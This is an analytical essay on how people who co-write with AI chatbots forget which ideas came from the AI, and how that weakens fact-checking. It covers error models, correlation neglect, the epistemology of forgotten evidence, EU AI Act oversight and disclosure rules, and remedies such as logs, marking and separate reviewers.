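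Let E be 100 and m be .35, the average share of recognised AI ideas that people claimed as their own after a week, according to the memory model of Zindulka and colleagues. Suppose she catches 60% of the errors in ideas she knows are the AI's (a = .6) but only 40% in ideas she thinks are hers (s = .4). She then misses 26 of the 65 errors in the first group and 21 of the 35 in the second, 47 in all. With a perfect memory she would have missed 40, so forgetting the source makes her miss seven more.

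Now suppose she checks her own ideas more strictly than the chatbot's, and catches 70% of the errors in ideas she believes are hers. She misses 26 errors in the first group and 10 or 11 in the second, or 36 or 37 in total. In this case, forgetting the source improves her review.

A little algebra shows why the result can go either way:

missed errors = E(1 − a) + E × m × (a − s)

The first part is what she would miss with a perfect memory. The second is the effect of forgetting, and its sign depends only on whether a is larger than s. Experiments with strangers' arguments suggest that it is, but research on automation suggests that it may not be. With a better estimate of m, we would know how large the effect is, but not whether it is harmful.

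Even with the pessimistic numbers, 40 of the 47 missed errors are unrelated to memory. The writer could make up for all her forgetting by catching 71% instead of 60% of the errors in ideas she knows are the AI's.

The formula also leaves out errors in her own ideas, which on the pessimistic numbers she checks more strictly if she wrongly credits them to the AI. Suppose her memos contain another 100 errors in her own ideas. With a perfect memory she would miss 60 of these, since she catches only 40% of the errors in ideas she believes are hers. If she credits the AI with 26% of her own ideas, as people did on average in the same memory model, she misses about 55. Mistaking the AI's ideas for hers adds seven missed errors and mistaking hers for the AI's removes five, so she misses about 102 in total instead of 100. The two effects nearly cancel because she and the AI made equally many errors.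 If most of the errors are in the AI's ideas, as in the analyst's memo, the stricter checking of her own ideas offsets much less of the harm.

All this assumes that errors are as common in the ideas she claims as in the ones she attributes correctly. That may be wrong. People mostly claim ideas they have developed, and they may notice errors while developing them. If so, the claimed ideas would contain fewer errors and forgetting would do less harm.

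### What happens while the memo waits

The analyst can review her memo the same afternoon, the next day, or the following Monday. The longer she waits, the more of the chatbot's ideas she is likely to mistake for her own, so m rises with the delay.

How fast m rises over time is uncertain, because Zindulka and colleagues tested people only once. The best guide is the two-column experiment by Hollins and colleagues, in which the share of a human partner's ideas that people misplaced rose from 9.4% after one day to 22.1% after a week. In a similar experiment in which different people recalled each partner's ideas, the averages imply a rise from 9.0% to 24.3%. People therefore made roughly 40% as many of these errors after a day as after a week. If AI ideas follow the same pattern, an m of .35 after a week would have been about .15 after a day.

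The memory model gives an upper limit for m. People who had forgotten an idea's source guessed that it was theirs 57% of the time, so m would be .57 if the analyst forgot every source and guessed the same way. The table shows the effect on 100 errors in AI ideas if a stays at .6.

| When the analyst reviews | m | Missed if s = .4 | Missed if s = .7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, remembering every source | 0 | 40 | 40 |
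| After a day | .15 | 43 | 38.5 |
| After a week | .35 | 47 | 36.5 |
| After forgetting every source | .57 | 51.4 | 34.3 |

The table probably overstates how well she would remember the source of an idea like the port, which she wrote out herself. People in the experiment claimed about 62% of such ideas as their own after only a week, which would put the missed errors at 52 if s is .4. The last column oddly implies that an analyst who trusts the chatbot more than herself should review her memos as late as possible. The table also keeps a and s fixed, although a week away from a text may help people see its faults regardless of who they think wrote it.

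Reviewing the same afternoon is probably safer than reviewing the next day, but the evidence on very short delays conflicts. *Dissociated Forgetting Patterns in Item Versus Source Memory* reports three experiments, each with 164 to 210 people, on memory for pictures and their locations on a screen. People forgot none of the locations over about ten minutes but a substantial share by the next day. But Bornstein and LeCompte (1995), in *A comparison of item and source forgetting*, cite two earlier sets of experiments, including the word puzzle with a computer partner, in which source memory got worse within minutes.

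Bornstein and LeCompte had 48 students listen to words in a male or a female voice, then tested them immediately and after 30 minutes, two days and a week. Memory for the voice declined over the week but stayed above chance. In a second experiment, students had to remember whether they had completed a word themselves (for example, by filling in the gaps in "b_u_") or had seen or heard it whole. They were better at this than at telling seen words from heard ones, but both kinds of memory had declined after two days.

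In both experiments, people forgot the words as fast as they forgot the source. Brown and Halliday found in 1991 that people forgot the source faster, with 2.3 source errors for every forgotten item at first and 3.2 after a week. If the analyst forgets both a sentence and its source, the sentence will look unfamiliar when she rereads the memo, and she may wonder where it came from. She is more likely to forget only the source, since people in the co-writing experiment still recognised nearly all the sentences they had written themselves. The sentence will then look familiar, and she will have no reason to question where it came from.

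### When the second opinion is a copy of the first

The analyst's review may also be worth less than it seems if part of what she compares the chatbot's claims with came from the chatbot. The first model leaves out this problem, which can arise even when she is as strict with her own ideas as with the chatbot's, so that a equals s and forgetting the source adds no missed errors.

Suppose the analyst and the chatbot each judge whether 100 claims about suppliers are true or false. Each judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong about a claim when the chatbot is. They are both right about 64 claims (100 × 0.8 × 0.8), both wrong about 4 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), and disagree about the other 32. So they agree on 68 claims and are right about 64 of those, or 94%, compared with 80% for either alone.

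Suppose that half of her judgements are really the chatbot's, which she picked up in earlier sessions and remembers as hers. On those 50 claims the two always agree, and they are right about 40 and wrong about ten. On the other 50 claims her judgements are still her own, so they are both right about 32 and both wrong about two, and they disagree about 16.

| Of 100 claims | Independent judgements | Half of hers are copies |
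|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Disagree | 32 | 16 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 94% (64 of 68) | 86% (72 of 84) |

The analyst still judges 80 claims correctly, and she still objects whenever her view differs from the chatbot's. But her view cannot differ on the claims she copied. Her disagreement used to expose 16 of the chatbot's 20 mistakes, and now it exposes eight. She also sees more agreement than before, which could easily persuade her that the chatbot has become more reliable.

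Copying causes this loss, and remembering the source would not undo it. But remembering would let her tell which agreements are less reliable, and she could then look up those claims. When she and the chatbot agree, they are right 94% of the time on claims she judged for herself, but only 80% of the time on claims she copied. If she thinks every judgement is hers, she will trust all 84 agreements equally and expect about five to be wrong, when 12 are.

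Suppose that on the second Monday she pastes the memo into the chatbot and asks it to check the facts. It replies that both warehouses ship through the same port. If she remembers that the chatbot supplied the port, she will see that it has only repeated itself, but if she thinks she found the port herself, the reply will look like confirmation from a second source.

The memory results make it conceivable that half of her judgements are copies, as assumed here. Suppose she contributes 100 ideas and the chatbot contributes 200. At the average rates, she correctly claims 74 of her own ideas and wrongly claims 70 of the chatbot's, so nearly half of the ideas she considers hers are the chatbot's. However, people may become more cautious about claiming ideas when they know that the chatbot supplied most of them, and results about ideas may not apply to yes-or-no judgements.

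The loss is larger when questions have more than two possible answers. If each question has four wrong answers, and people and chatbots who err pick among them at random, two independent judges will seldom choose the same wrong one. Their agreement is right about 98% of the time, and copying half of the judgements cuts this to 87%. But people and AI models are rarely fully independent even without copying. If the analyst and the chatbot have both relied on the same outdated trade directory, their agreement was already right less than 94% of the time, so copying lowers that figure by less.

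### Counting one source twice

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's recommendation. If she ignores the overlap, she counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate.

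*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes two problems that arise when a person and an AI share information. The AI's information adds less to what the person already knows, and a person who doesn't realise this also gives the shared part too much weight. The analyst has both problems. When she and the chatbot agree, they are right 86% of the time instead of 94%, but she still treats their agreement as 94% reliable.

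People neglect overlap even when they know about it, as Enke and Zimmermann (2019) showed in a laboratory experiment in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container, using independent estimates from four computers that were each right on average but imprecise. In one condition, participants saw the first computer's estimate directly and received the other three through intermediaries, who each reported the average of the first computer's estimate and one of the others.

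Suppose the first computer estimates 40 and the other three each estimate 80. The intermediaries each report 60, the average of 40 and 80, so a participant sees 40, 60, 60 and 60. These average 55, but the best estimate is 70, the average of the four original numbers. Participants knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could have figured out the original 80s. Someone who averages what she sees gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

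Enke and Zimmermann scored this error from 0 for people who fully corrected for the overlap to 1 for people who ignored it. The median score was .68 among the 47 people with overlapping numbers and .05 among the 47 who saw the four original estimates. Tripling the payments made no difference (the medians were .65 and .02, reported in an appendix). A model that sorted participants with overlapping numbers into two types put 17% in a group that corrected almost perfectly and 83% in a group that mostly did not. Many people made the same mistake with two newspaper articles on German economic growth, where one article's forecast drew on the other's.

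Most participants could do the arithmetic but did not think to do it. In a simpler version of the task, the median person made no error, and drawing people's attention to the overlap had a large effect. The analyst has a harder problem because participants knew the overlap was there, whereas she would first have to remember that the port came from the chatbot.

People can also know that independent sources are more believable and still not apply that knowledge. Across four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion that several sources had drawn from a single original source as in one that rested on several independent sources, even right after saying that independent sources would be more believable.

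In at least one setting, though, people seem to have avoided double-counting, probably because they remembered who had told them what. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) ran a four-day online game with 789 students at a US university. To win cinema tickets, students had to answer three questions, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found a treasure. Each student received a suggested answer to each question, and 55% of the suggestions were right. Students could talk to each other and change their answers, and 61.3% of the final answers were right.

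A suggestion could reach a student through several friends. If students had counted it again each time they heard it, such suggestions should have had more influence than the extra chance of hearing them would explain. Mobius and colleagues found no sign of this. They conclude that students probably passed on the name of the original source along with the answer, as in "Anna's hint said Napoleon". Other researchers did find double-counting in laboratory experiments where people couldn't pass on the source's name. Mobius and colleagues inferred that students named their sources from the pattern of answers and did not observe it. If they are right, source memory protects people from counting one source twice, and an analyst who has forgotten that the port came from the chatbot has lost that protection.

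People's distrust of AI might partly protect them. Bennouna found that too little trust can compensate for correlation neglect, because a person who gives the AI's answer too little weight does less damage by counting it twice. In ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with AI models, people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, though its help still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people can only discount information they recognise as the AI's, so an analyst who mistook the AI's idea for her own would not discount it, however wary of chatbots she was. Nobody seems to have tested this.

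The same problem can spread through an office. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) shows mathematically that when people don't account for repetition, a person's influence on a group depends partly on how well connected she is, as well as on how accurate she is. A chatbot that everyone consults is very well connected. If three members of the purchasing committee have asked it about the supplier and later remember its answers as their own views, four people will seem to agree when the committee reads the analyst's memo.

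### Beliefs whose grounds people have forgotten

People can't reasonably be expected to remember where they learned everything. Most of us couldn't say how we know the boiling point of water, and we are right to believe it anyway. If a belief needs good reasons, how can it stay justified after a person has forgotten them? Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence.

In 1999 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described Sally, who read in a newspaper's science section that broccoli is good for you. She has forgotten where she read it but still believes it, and her belief seems justified. Goldman then changed the source to a disreputable tabloid. Sally has forgotten the source in this version too, so her present state of mind could be exactly the same, but her belief now seems unjustified. Goldman concluded that justification depends partly on a belief's history. His opponents think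 it depends on the evidence a person has now, such as how vivid the memory is and how reliable she knows her memory to be, so they consider Sally equally justified in both versions.

McGrath points out in *The justification of memory beliefs* that this debate often confuses whether a belief has a good history with whether a person is justified in keeping it. On the second Monday, the analyst seems to remember working out that the warehouses share a port, and nothing makes her doubt it, so it may be reasonable for her to keep believing it. But the belief has a bad history, because she got it from a chatbot and nobody checked it. We can consider her blameless for signing the memo and still treat her signature as poor evidence about the port.

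The purchasing committee should care mostly about how the claim got into the memo, because that determines how likely it is to be true. Many philosophers think memory can preserve a belief's original justification but cannot add to it. If they are right, the claim is as unchecked after a week in the analyst's memory as it was on the first Monday, even though it now feels like knowledge to the analyst.

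She has also forgotten her reason for doubt, which was more useful than evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists forgotten defeat as a separate problem, in which a person once had a reason to doubt a belief but no longer remembers that reason. On the first Monday the analyst knew that the port came from a chatbot and that chatbots sometimes get facts about companies wrong, so she had a reason to look the port up. By the second Monday she has forgotten that reason but still holds the belief.

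### Does the origin of a good idea matter?

Someone could object that this makes too much of where ideas come from. The analyst considered the chatbot's suggestion and included it for good reasons. An idea's merit depends on the reasons for it, which are the same whether she thought of it herself or read it in a chat. On this view, once she has endorsed the point, a review can treat it as hers.

This is right for part of the memo. The chatbot argued that if both warehouses ship through one port, a single strike would stop all deliveries. She can test that reasoning completely by thinking it through, so knowing its origin adds nothing. The same is true of a calculation she has redone or a fact she has looked up.

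The analyst cannot tell just by thinking whether the warehouses share a port. Her only grounds for believing they do are that the chatbot said so, and the strength of those grounds depends on how often the chatbot is right. The source still matters after a partial check. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's claims about suppliers are false, compared with 5% of the analyst's own, and that her review catches 60% of false claims and never rejects a true one. Of 1,000 claims from the chatbot, 800 true ones and 80 false ones pass, so 9% of the approved claims are false. Of 1,000 claims of her own, 950 true ones and 20 false ones pass, so 2% of the approved claims are false. After the same review, an approved claim from the chatbot is more than four times as likely to be false as one of her own.

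If the chatbot were the more reliable of the two, knowing that a claim came from it would be a reason for more confidence, not less. The difference shrinks as her review improves, and it would disappear if she caught every false claim. So the objection holds to the extent that her reasons for accepting an idea amount to a complete check.

Shared errors are the other reason to keep track of origins. Even if the analyst has good reasons for a claim, she needs to know whether a second opinion is independent of the first before she lets it raise her confidence. The chatbot's later confirmation of the port adds almost nothing if she accepted the port because the chatbot said so, but it adds something if she found the port in a shipping record of her own. Endorsing an idea can therefore restore her independence if she found grounds for it that did not come from the AI. An idea she tested in this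 way should not count among the copies in the second model, even if she wrongly remembers having thought of it.

Reasons people find after accepting an idea support it less than they seem to. The writer who accepted a suggested sentence about social media and then supported it from his own experience had looked only for examples that agreed with it. He would probably have found one for the opposite claim too if he had looked.

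The hardest cases are judgements that nobody can look up, such as whether the port is the most serious risk in the deal. The analyst's endorsement is some evidence here, but weaker evidence than the endorsement of a colleague who had never seen the chatbot's list.

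## Disclosure rules, records and separate reviewers

Lawmakers, publishers and courts have begun to set rules for text that people write with AI. Many of these rules rely on someone to recognise AI content, review it properly or state afterwards what the AI contributed. Source confusion makes AI content harder to recognise and declare, but it need not prevent a proper review.

### Oversight under Article 14

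Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems that screen job applicants. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply such a system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the law calls automation bias.

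This suits an overseer who can see the system's output, such as a score beside a job application. It would do little to help the analyst on the second Monday, who believes the sentence about the port is hers. Article 14 doesn't mention this kind of error.

Awareness of bias may not be enough, even when people know they are looking at AI output. General warnings did not change the opinions of people who wrote with a biased assistant, or how often writers edited AI paragraphs about their own politics. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A supplier can explain automation bias in a manual, but the overseer's employer decides how much time she has for each case.

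Article 14 does not yet apply to most of the systems it was written for. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027. The analyst's memo would probably fall outside these rules anyway, since using a general chatbot to compare suppliers is not one of the listed uses.

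### When a human review replaces the label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required anyone who uses AI professionally to tell readers when they have used it to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. They don't have to disclose this if a named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

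In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must include checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or approving a text without engaging with what it says is not enough. As one example of inadequate review, the Commission describes a website where a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles and a human editor then checks only the grammar.

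The analyst's review of her memo would fail this test, since she read it through but looked nothing up. Source confusion does no harm to a review that checks every fact. A reviewer who met the standard would have found the mistake about the port without knowing who had suggested it.

Reviewers have limited time and have to choose what to check. The guidelines don't require the reviewer to be someone other than the writer, although several of the examples, such as academic peer review, involve a separate person. A writer with the relevant expertise could apparently review text she had produced with an AI and decide from memory which claims to look up.

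The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) doesn't require publishers to keep a record of each review either. The code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can adequately demonstrate compliance by following it. Media companies that sign it may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other companies that sign must have a policy that names the person with editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. Recording what the AI contributed to a text is optional.

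This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork. But if someone later asks whether anyone checked a particular claim, the only evidence may be the reviewer's memory. Reviewers can also misremember what they checked, just as the pilots remembered signals that had never appeared.

The European Commission says the rule also excludes texts that stay within an organisation, such as the analyst's memo, and a consultant's advice to a client. The rule could apply if the analyst's company put the same passage in a report for investors on its public website. *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release about the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, describes the rule more broadly, as a disclosure duty for content created for commercial purposes.

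Even then, the sentence about the port might not need a label. Article 50(4) is about text that an AI generated or manipulated, and the analyst wrote the sentence herself. The guidelines discuss AI systems that rewrite people's text, but not people who put an AI's idea into their own words. If the rule doesn't cover such sentences, it leaves out the kind of AI contribution that people most often mistake for their own.

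A company that drafted a text with AI before 2 August 2026 but publishes it later has to label it, unless the text qualifies for the exception. Someone therefore has to remember or find out how an older draft was written, perhaps after its author has left the company.

### Declaring AI use from memory

Some institutions require people who finished writing long ago to declare what an AI contributed. Zindulka and colleagues give the publisher Elsevier as an example. When a publisher updates its policy on generative AI, authors may have to disclose AI help with manuscripts they drafted before the update.

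They add that courts may require lawyers to specify which parts of a document an AI generated, sometimes months after filing it. Their example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a New York judge fined lawyers over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The penalty set no standing rule about disclosure, but the lawyers did have to explain to the judge, after filing the brief, where its material had come from.

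Declarations like these could be badly wrong. Suppose a writer produces ten solutions in each of the four workflows that Zindulka and colleagues tested. A week later she recognises all 40 and has to list the 20 whose ideas came from an AI. At the accuracy rates in the experiment, she would list about 12 of those, leave out the other eight, and wrongly include about four of her own ideas. A reader of her declaration could not tell which entries were wrong.

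In the press release, Zindulka therefore calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose details of their AI use in coursework "based on memory alone", and recommends documenting the process from the start. He also wants AI designers and the people who write labelling guidelines to take the findings into account.

The objection is convincing for declarations about particular ideas or passages. It is weaker for a general statement such as "I used ChatGPT for brainstorming", because a student who writes this needs to remember only that she used the tool. Many publishers and universities may want no more than that. But a general statement does little to help a reviewer decide which sentences to check.

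The experiment also supports Zindulka's criticism better than his recommendation. It showed that unaided memory is unreliable, but no group kept records, so it couldn't show how much records help.

### What each remedy is meant to change

Some remedies preserve information about a text's source, while others improve the check on the text even when the writer doesn't remember the source. The table shows which remedies do each, and what researchers appear to have tested with AI so far.

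| Remedy | What it is meant to improve | Tests with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of prompts and AI contributions | Knowledge of the source | Tools exist, but apparently no test of source memory or error detection |
| Visible marking of AI text | Knowledge of the source | One small experiment on whether knowing the source helps people find errors |
| Attention to origin while writing | Knowledge of the source | None |
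| Keeping a task wholly human or wholly AI | Knowledge of the source | Source memory after a week |
| Writing one's own view first | Both | Independence of ideas, but not source memory |
| Review by someone who did not co-write | The check | No comparison with review by the writer |
| Rereading one's draft as a stranger's | The check | None |

### Logs of prompts and AI contributions

With a log, writers can check a record instead of relying on memory. HaLLMark, a writing tool that Hoque and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps a history of the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Zindulka and colleagues point out that its designers justified it by accountability, ownership and outside policies, not by the limits of memory. Newer tools such as IRIS let people explore how a document developed. Most chatbots also keep a conversation history, which would have been enough to show the analyst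 where the port came from.

A log can mislead if it records the wrong thing. The analyst typed the sentence about the port by hand, so a keystroke log would show it as her own work. Software has had this problem for years. Zindulka and colleagues cite studies of code repositories in which people who program for their own purposes often claimed copied snippets as their own. A repository usually records who added a line, but not where that person found it. To trace the claim about the port, a log would have to link the sentence in the memo to a message in the chat, even though the two share few words.

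People also have to look at the log. The analyst feels sure that the port was her idea, so she has no reason to search a week-old conversation for it. Because writers can be confident and wrong about an idea's source, a log would probably help more if the software automatically showed the source beside each sentence during the final review.

Logging takes the writer little effort if the software does it automatically, but it reduces her privacy, because a full log contains her abandoned ideas, her mistakes and everything she asked the chatbot. Many people already hide their AI use at work, and if managers could read the log, some would probably switch to a private account that the log doesn't cover. Letting the writer keep the log to herself would reduce this problem, but then a separate reviewer couldn't use it.

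### Marking AI text and ideas

Visible marking shows the writer where the text came from when she rereads it. In the source monitoring framework, it restores a perceptual detail that has faded from memory. The mark has to last, however, unlike the grey text in the editor by Zhang and colleagues, which turned black as soon as a writer accepted it.

Most editors that mark AI text mark its wording, which doesn't help when the writer rewords an AI's idea. IdeationWeb, a brainstorming tool by Shen and colleagues, comes closer to what the analyst needs. It shows ideas as nodes in a diagram like a mind map, with different colours for human and AI ideas. If the analyst had planned her memo in such a diagram, the port would have kept the AI's colour whatever words she later used for it. Zindulka and colleagues mention the tool as an example of tracking AI use, but they didn't test whether colours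 help people remember.

Machine-readable marks have the same weakness as marks on wording. The European Commission lists digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks among the ways AI companies can make their output detectable by software. These marks are attached to the output, so they are lost when a person reads the suggestion and writes the idea in her own words.

Mixed text is also hard to label. The code lets a publisher label just the part of a text that an AI generated or changed. It provides one icon for fully AI-generated content and another for AI-modified content, because user tests found that icons with an explanatory word were easier to notice and understand. But a sentence that a writer and an AI have revised 20 times fits neither category well, and there is no obvious rule for when it stops being the AI's.

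Noticing a mark also does not lead people to check the facts. The Commission states in the code that its labels indicate a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. In the experiments on headlines and health posts, labels did not help readers tell true claims from false ones. The main evidence that marking could improve a check is still the small experiment with programmers. Even if marks help, people may start to ignore them in a long document full of them.

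### Paying attention to origin while writing

Writers could also try to notice the source of each idea as they work. This might strengthen the memory itself, and it requires only concentration. Paying attention reduced errors in the older experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks and by Preston and Wegner.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people who write with a chatbot remember sources better when they expect to be asked about them. Hardly anyone in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues expected such a question, so the results come from people who had little reason to keep track. In a simple follow-up, researchers could tell half of the participants at the start that they would have to name the source of every idea a week later. If that half remembered sources much better than the others, training writers to pay attention to them might be worthwhile.

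Attention alone may not be enough, since people in the older experiments claimed other people's ideas as their own after improving them, even when the experimenters asked directly about the source. Writing also takes attention. A writer who is working out how long a company's stock would last during a strike has little left for remembering who mentioned the port. She could type "(chatbot)" after the sentence in two seconds, and then she would have a record and wouldn't need to remember.

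### Keeping a task wholly human or wholly AI

Zindulka and colleagues provide direct evidence on the effect of dividing the work cleanly between person and AI. People claimed far fewer of the AI's ideas as their own when they had also used the AI to write the sentences. The analyst could follow this pattern by writing up her two worries herself and putting the chatbot's risks, in their original wording, in a separate section.

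This may not improve memory of the idea at all, since people could have inferred its source from the sentence's style. That hardly matters for a reviewer, who can use a reliable clue in the text just as well as a memory.

Dividing the work cleanly helps with checking only if people are more lenient with ideas they believe are their own. The writer in the earlier example catches 60% of the errors in ideas she knows are the AI's and 40% of those in ideas she believes are hers. If dividing the work cuts the share of AI ideas she claims as her own from 62% to 21%, as in the experiment, she misses about 44 of every 100 errors in the AI's ideas instead of 52. But if she catches 70% of the errors in ideas she believes are hers, the same change makes her miss about four more per 100.

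Both results leave out what the analyst might notice while writing. If she works a suggestion into her own argument, she has to think about it, and may discover that she doesn't know which port the warehouses use. She loses that opportunity if she pastes the suggestion in. Writers who received finished AI paragraphs about their own opinions edited fewer than a quarter of them, so separating the AI's writing from the analyst's more cleanly could keep the source of each passage clear and still weaken the review. It would also remove much of the reason for writing with an AI, which is that each can build on what the other supplies.

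### Writing one's own view before asking

A writer who lists her ideas before she opens the chatbot has a dated record of them. Anything in the finished memo that isn't on the list came from the AI or came up later. The analyst's list would have included the exchange rate and the cash reserves, but not the port. The list also records her opinion from before the chatbot could influence it, which a log of the AI's contributions can't do.

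In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, thinking alone first kept people's ideas more independent of GPT-4's. But if a writer doesn't write down her ideas, the effort of thinking could make the chatbot's answer feel like her own.

Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making users wait before they saw an AI's suggestions led them to think more analytically about the suggestions and reduced their over-reliance on them. The users knew the suggestions came from an AI, so the experiment supports making people wait as a way to reduce automation bias, whatever its effect on memory.

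Making people write before they use a chatbot takes time and causes some irritation. In Joshi and Vogel's experiment, people found submitting a prompt more effortful and frustrating when they had to hold down a button or move a slider. A company could make its staff write first by locking the chatbot for five minutes, but people in a hurry would probably type a few words to get past the lock. Writing first is also impossible for someone who has no ideas yet, which is one of the most common reasons to ask a chatbot.

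### A reviewer who did not co-write

Separate review avoids several problems, some unrelated to memory. A colleague who had no part in the chatbot session can't mistake the chatbot's ideas for his own contributions to the memo. He also hasn't reread the text until he knows it by heart, and writing it hasn't changed his opinion of the port.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires something similar in one situation. An organisation that uses certain high-risk systems to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The European Commission says these people also need "training and authority", so a junior employee who confirms whatever a manager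 has already approved would not qualify.

The evidence that separate reviewers catch more is mostly indirect. The experiments by Trouche and colleagues did not use AI-generated arguments, and no experiment appears to have compared a co-writer's review with someone else's review of the same text. In *Brooks v. Lowe's*, the law clerk caught the invented quotations, but nobody reviewed the version that Claude produced afterwards.

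Under the European Commission's guidelines on published text, human-reviewed text loses its exception from labelling if an AI makes substantive changes after the review. An office could adopt a similar rule for internal documents and send any passage that an AI edits after the review back to the reviewer. Otherwise, a last request to make a memo more concise could introduce an error that nobody has read.

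A second reader doesn't have to be very good to make up for source confusion. In the earlier example, the writer missed 47 of the 100 errors in AI ideas, and would have missed 40 if she had remembered every source. A second reader could make up the difference by catching seven of the 47, or about 15%. One who caught 20% would leave about 38 errors, and one who caught 60% would leave about 19. The errors the writer missed are probably the harder ones to spot, so 60% may be optimistic, but 15% seems a modest target for somebody who looks things up.

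Several things could still make the second review worthless. The colleague might read the memo less carefully because he assumes the analyst has checked it, while she checks it less carefully because she expects him to. He might lack the knowledge to judge it, or ask the same chatbot whether the warehouses share a port. Fluent AI prose could also impress him as much as it impressed the readers who trusted political writers more when an AI had helped with the writing. These problems are less likely if the reviewer gets the supplier's documents along with the memo and looks at them before he hears the analyst's opinion.

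The main drawback of a separate reviewer is that a careful one has to repeat much of the work. A company that uses AI to save time may not want to use that time for review. Separate review is easier to justify for a memo used to decide a large contract than for a routine update.

### Rereading one's own draft as a stranger's

A writer without a colleague to ask could try to read her draft as though someone else had written it. The idea comes from experiments in which Trouche and colleagues deceived people about who had written the arguments. The writer would only be pretending, though, and there is no evidence that pretending has the same effect.

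Pretending doesn't make a text less familiar either, and familiarity seems to matter more than authorship in proofreading. Making the text harder to read might slow her down. Joshi and Vogel cite research in which people made fewer errors copying a text when it took more effort to view. But Preston and Wegner found that a hard-to-read font led people to claim more of their partner's solutions as their own, so a review that takes more effort might make the port seem even more like her own idea. Neither experiment involved checking facts, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

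A more promising version is for the analyst to ask, for each factual claim, what evidence she would want if an unfamiliar colleague had sent it to her. For the claim about the port, she would want a shipping record or a page on the supplier's website, and would notice that she had neither. She could do this without feeling that the text was a stranger's or remembering where the claim came from. Checking a dozen claims at ten minutes each would take two hours, which is longer than a normal reading, but she could start with the claims that would do the most damage if wrong.

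### When ownership and source memory conflict

Designers of writing tools often try to make people feel more ownership of text they produce with AI. They have good reasons, since writers dislike losing the sense that a text is theirs, and feeling ownership may make them take more responsibility for it. But some of the same designs could also make it easier for writers to claim the AI's ideas as their own.

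In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people felt more ownership of the text when the AI imitated their writing style, and they used more of the AI's text. Zhang and colleagues reason that suggestions in a writer's own voice may feel more consistent with who she is. But the imitation also removes a clue to which sentences came from the AI, and using more AI text gives people more opportunities to be wrong about its source.

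Asking people to do more work creates a similar problem. Longer prompts and manual integration of suggestions are both associated with a stronger sense of ownership, and effort is one of the clues people use to decide whether an idea was theirs. Even copying may cause confusion. Zindulka and colleagues describe an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out sentences the experimenter gave them, and later misattributed a large proportion of the material. A tool that made writers retype each AI suggestion might therefore strengthen their sense of ownership and weaken their memory of the source.

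The conflict is only a possibility, because none of the studies of these designs reports whether people remembered the source. Stronger ownership might also lead writers to check more, as the survey of developers tentatively suggested, and the extra care could outweigh the confusion. Researchers could test this by adding a source memory test and a few planted errors to the next ownership experiment. A tool can still encourage people to work on AI suggestions while keeping a lasting mark of where each idea came from. The mark might weaken the sense of ownership the design is meant to create, since it would remind the analyst every time she opened the memo that the port was the chatbot's idea.
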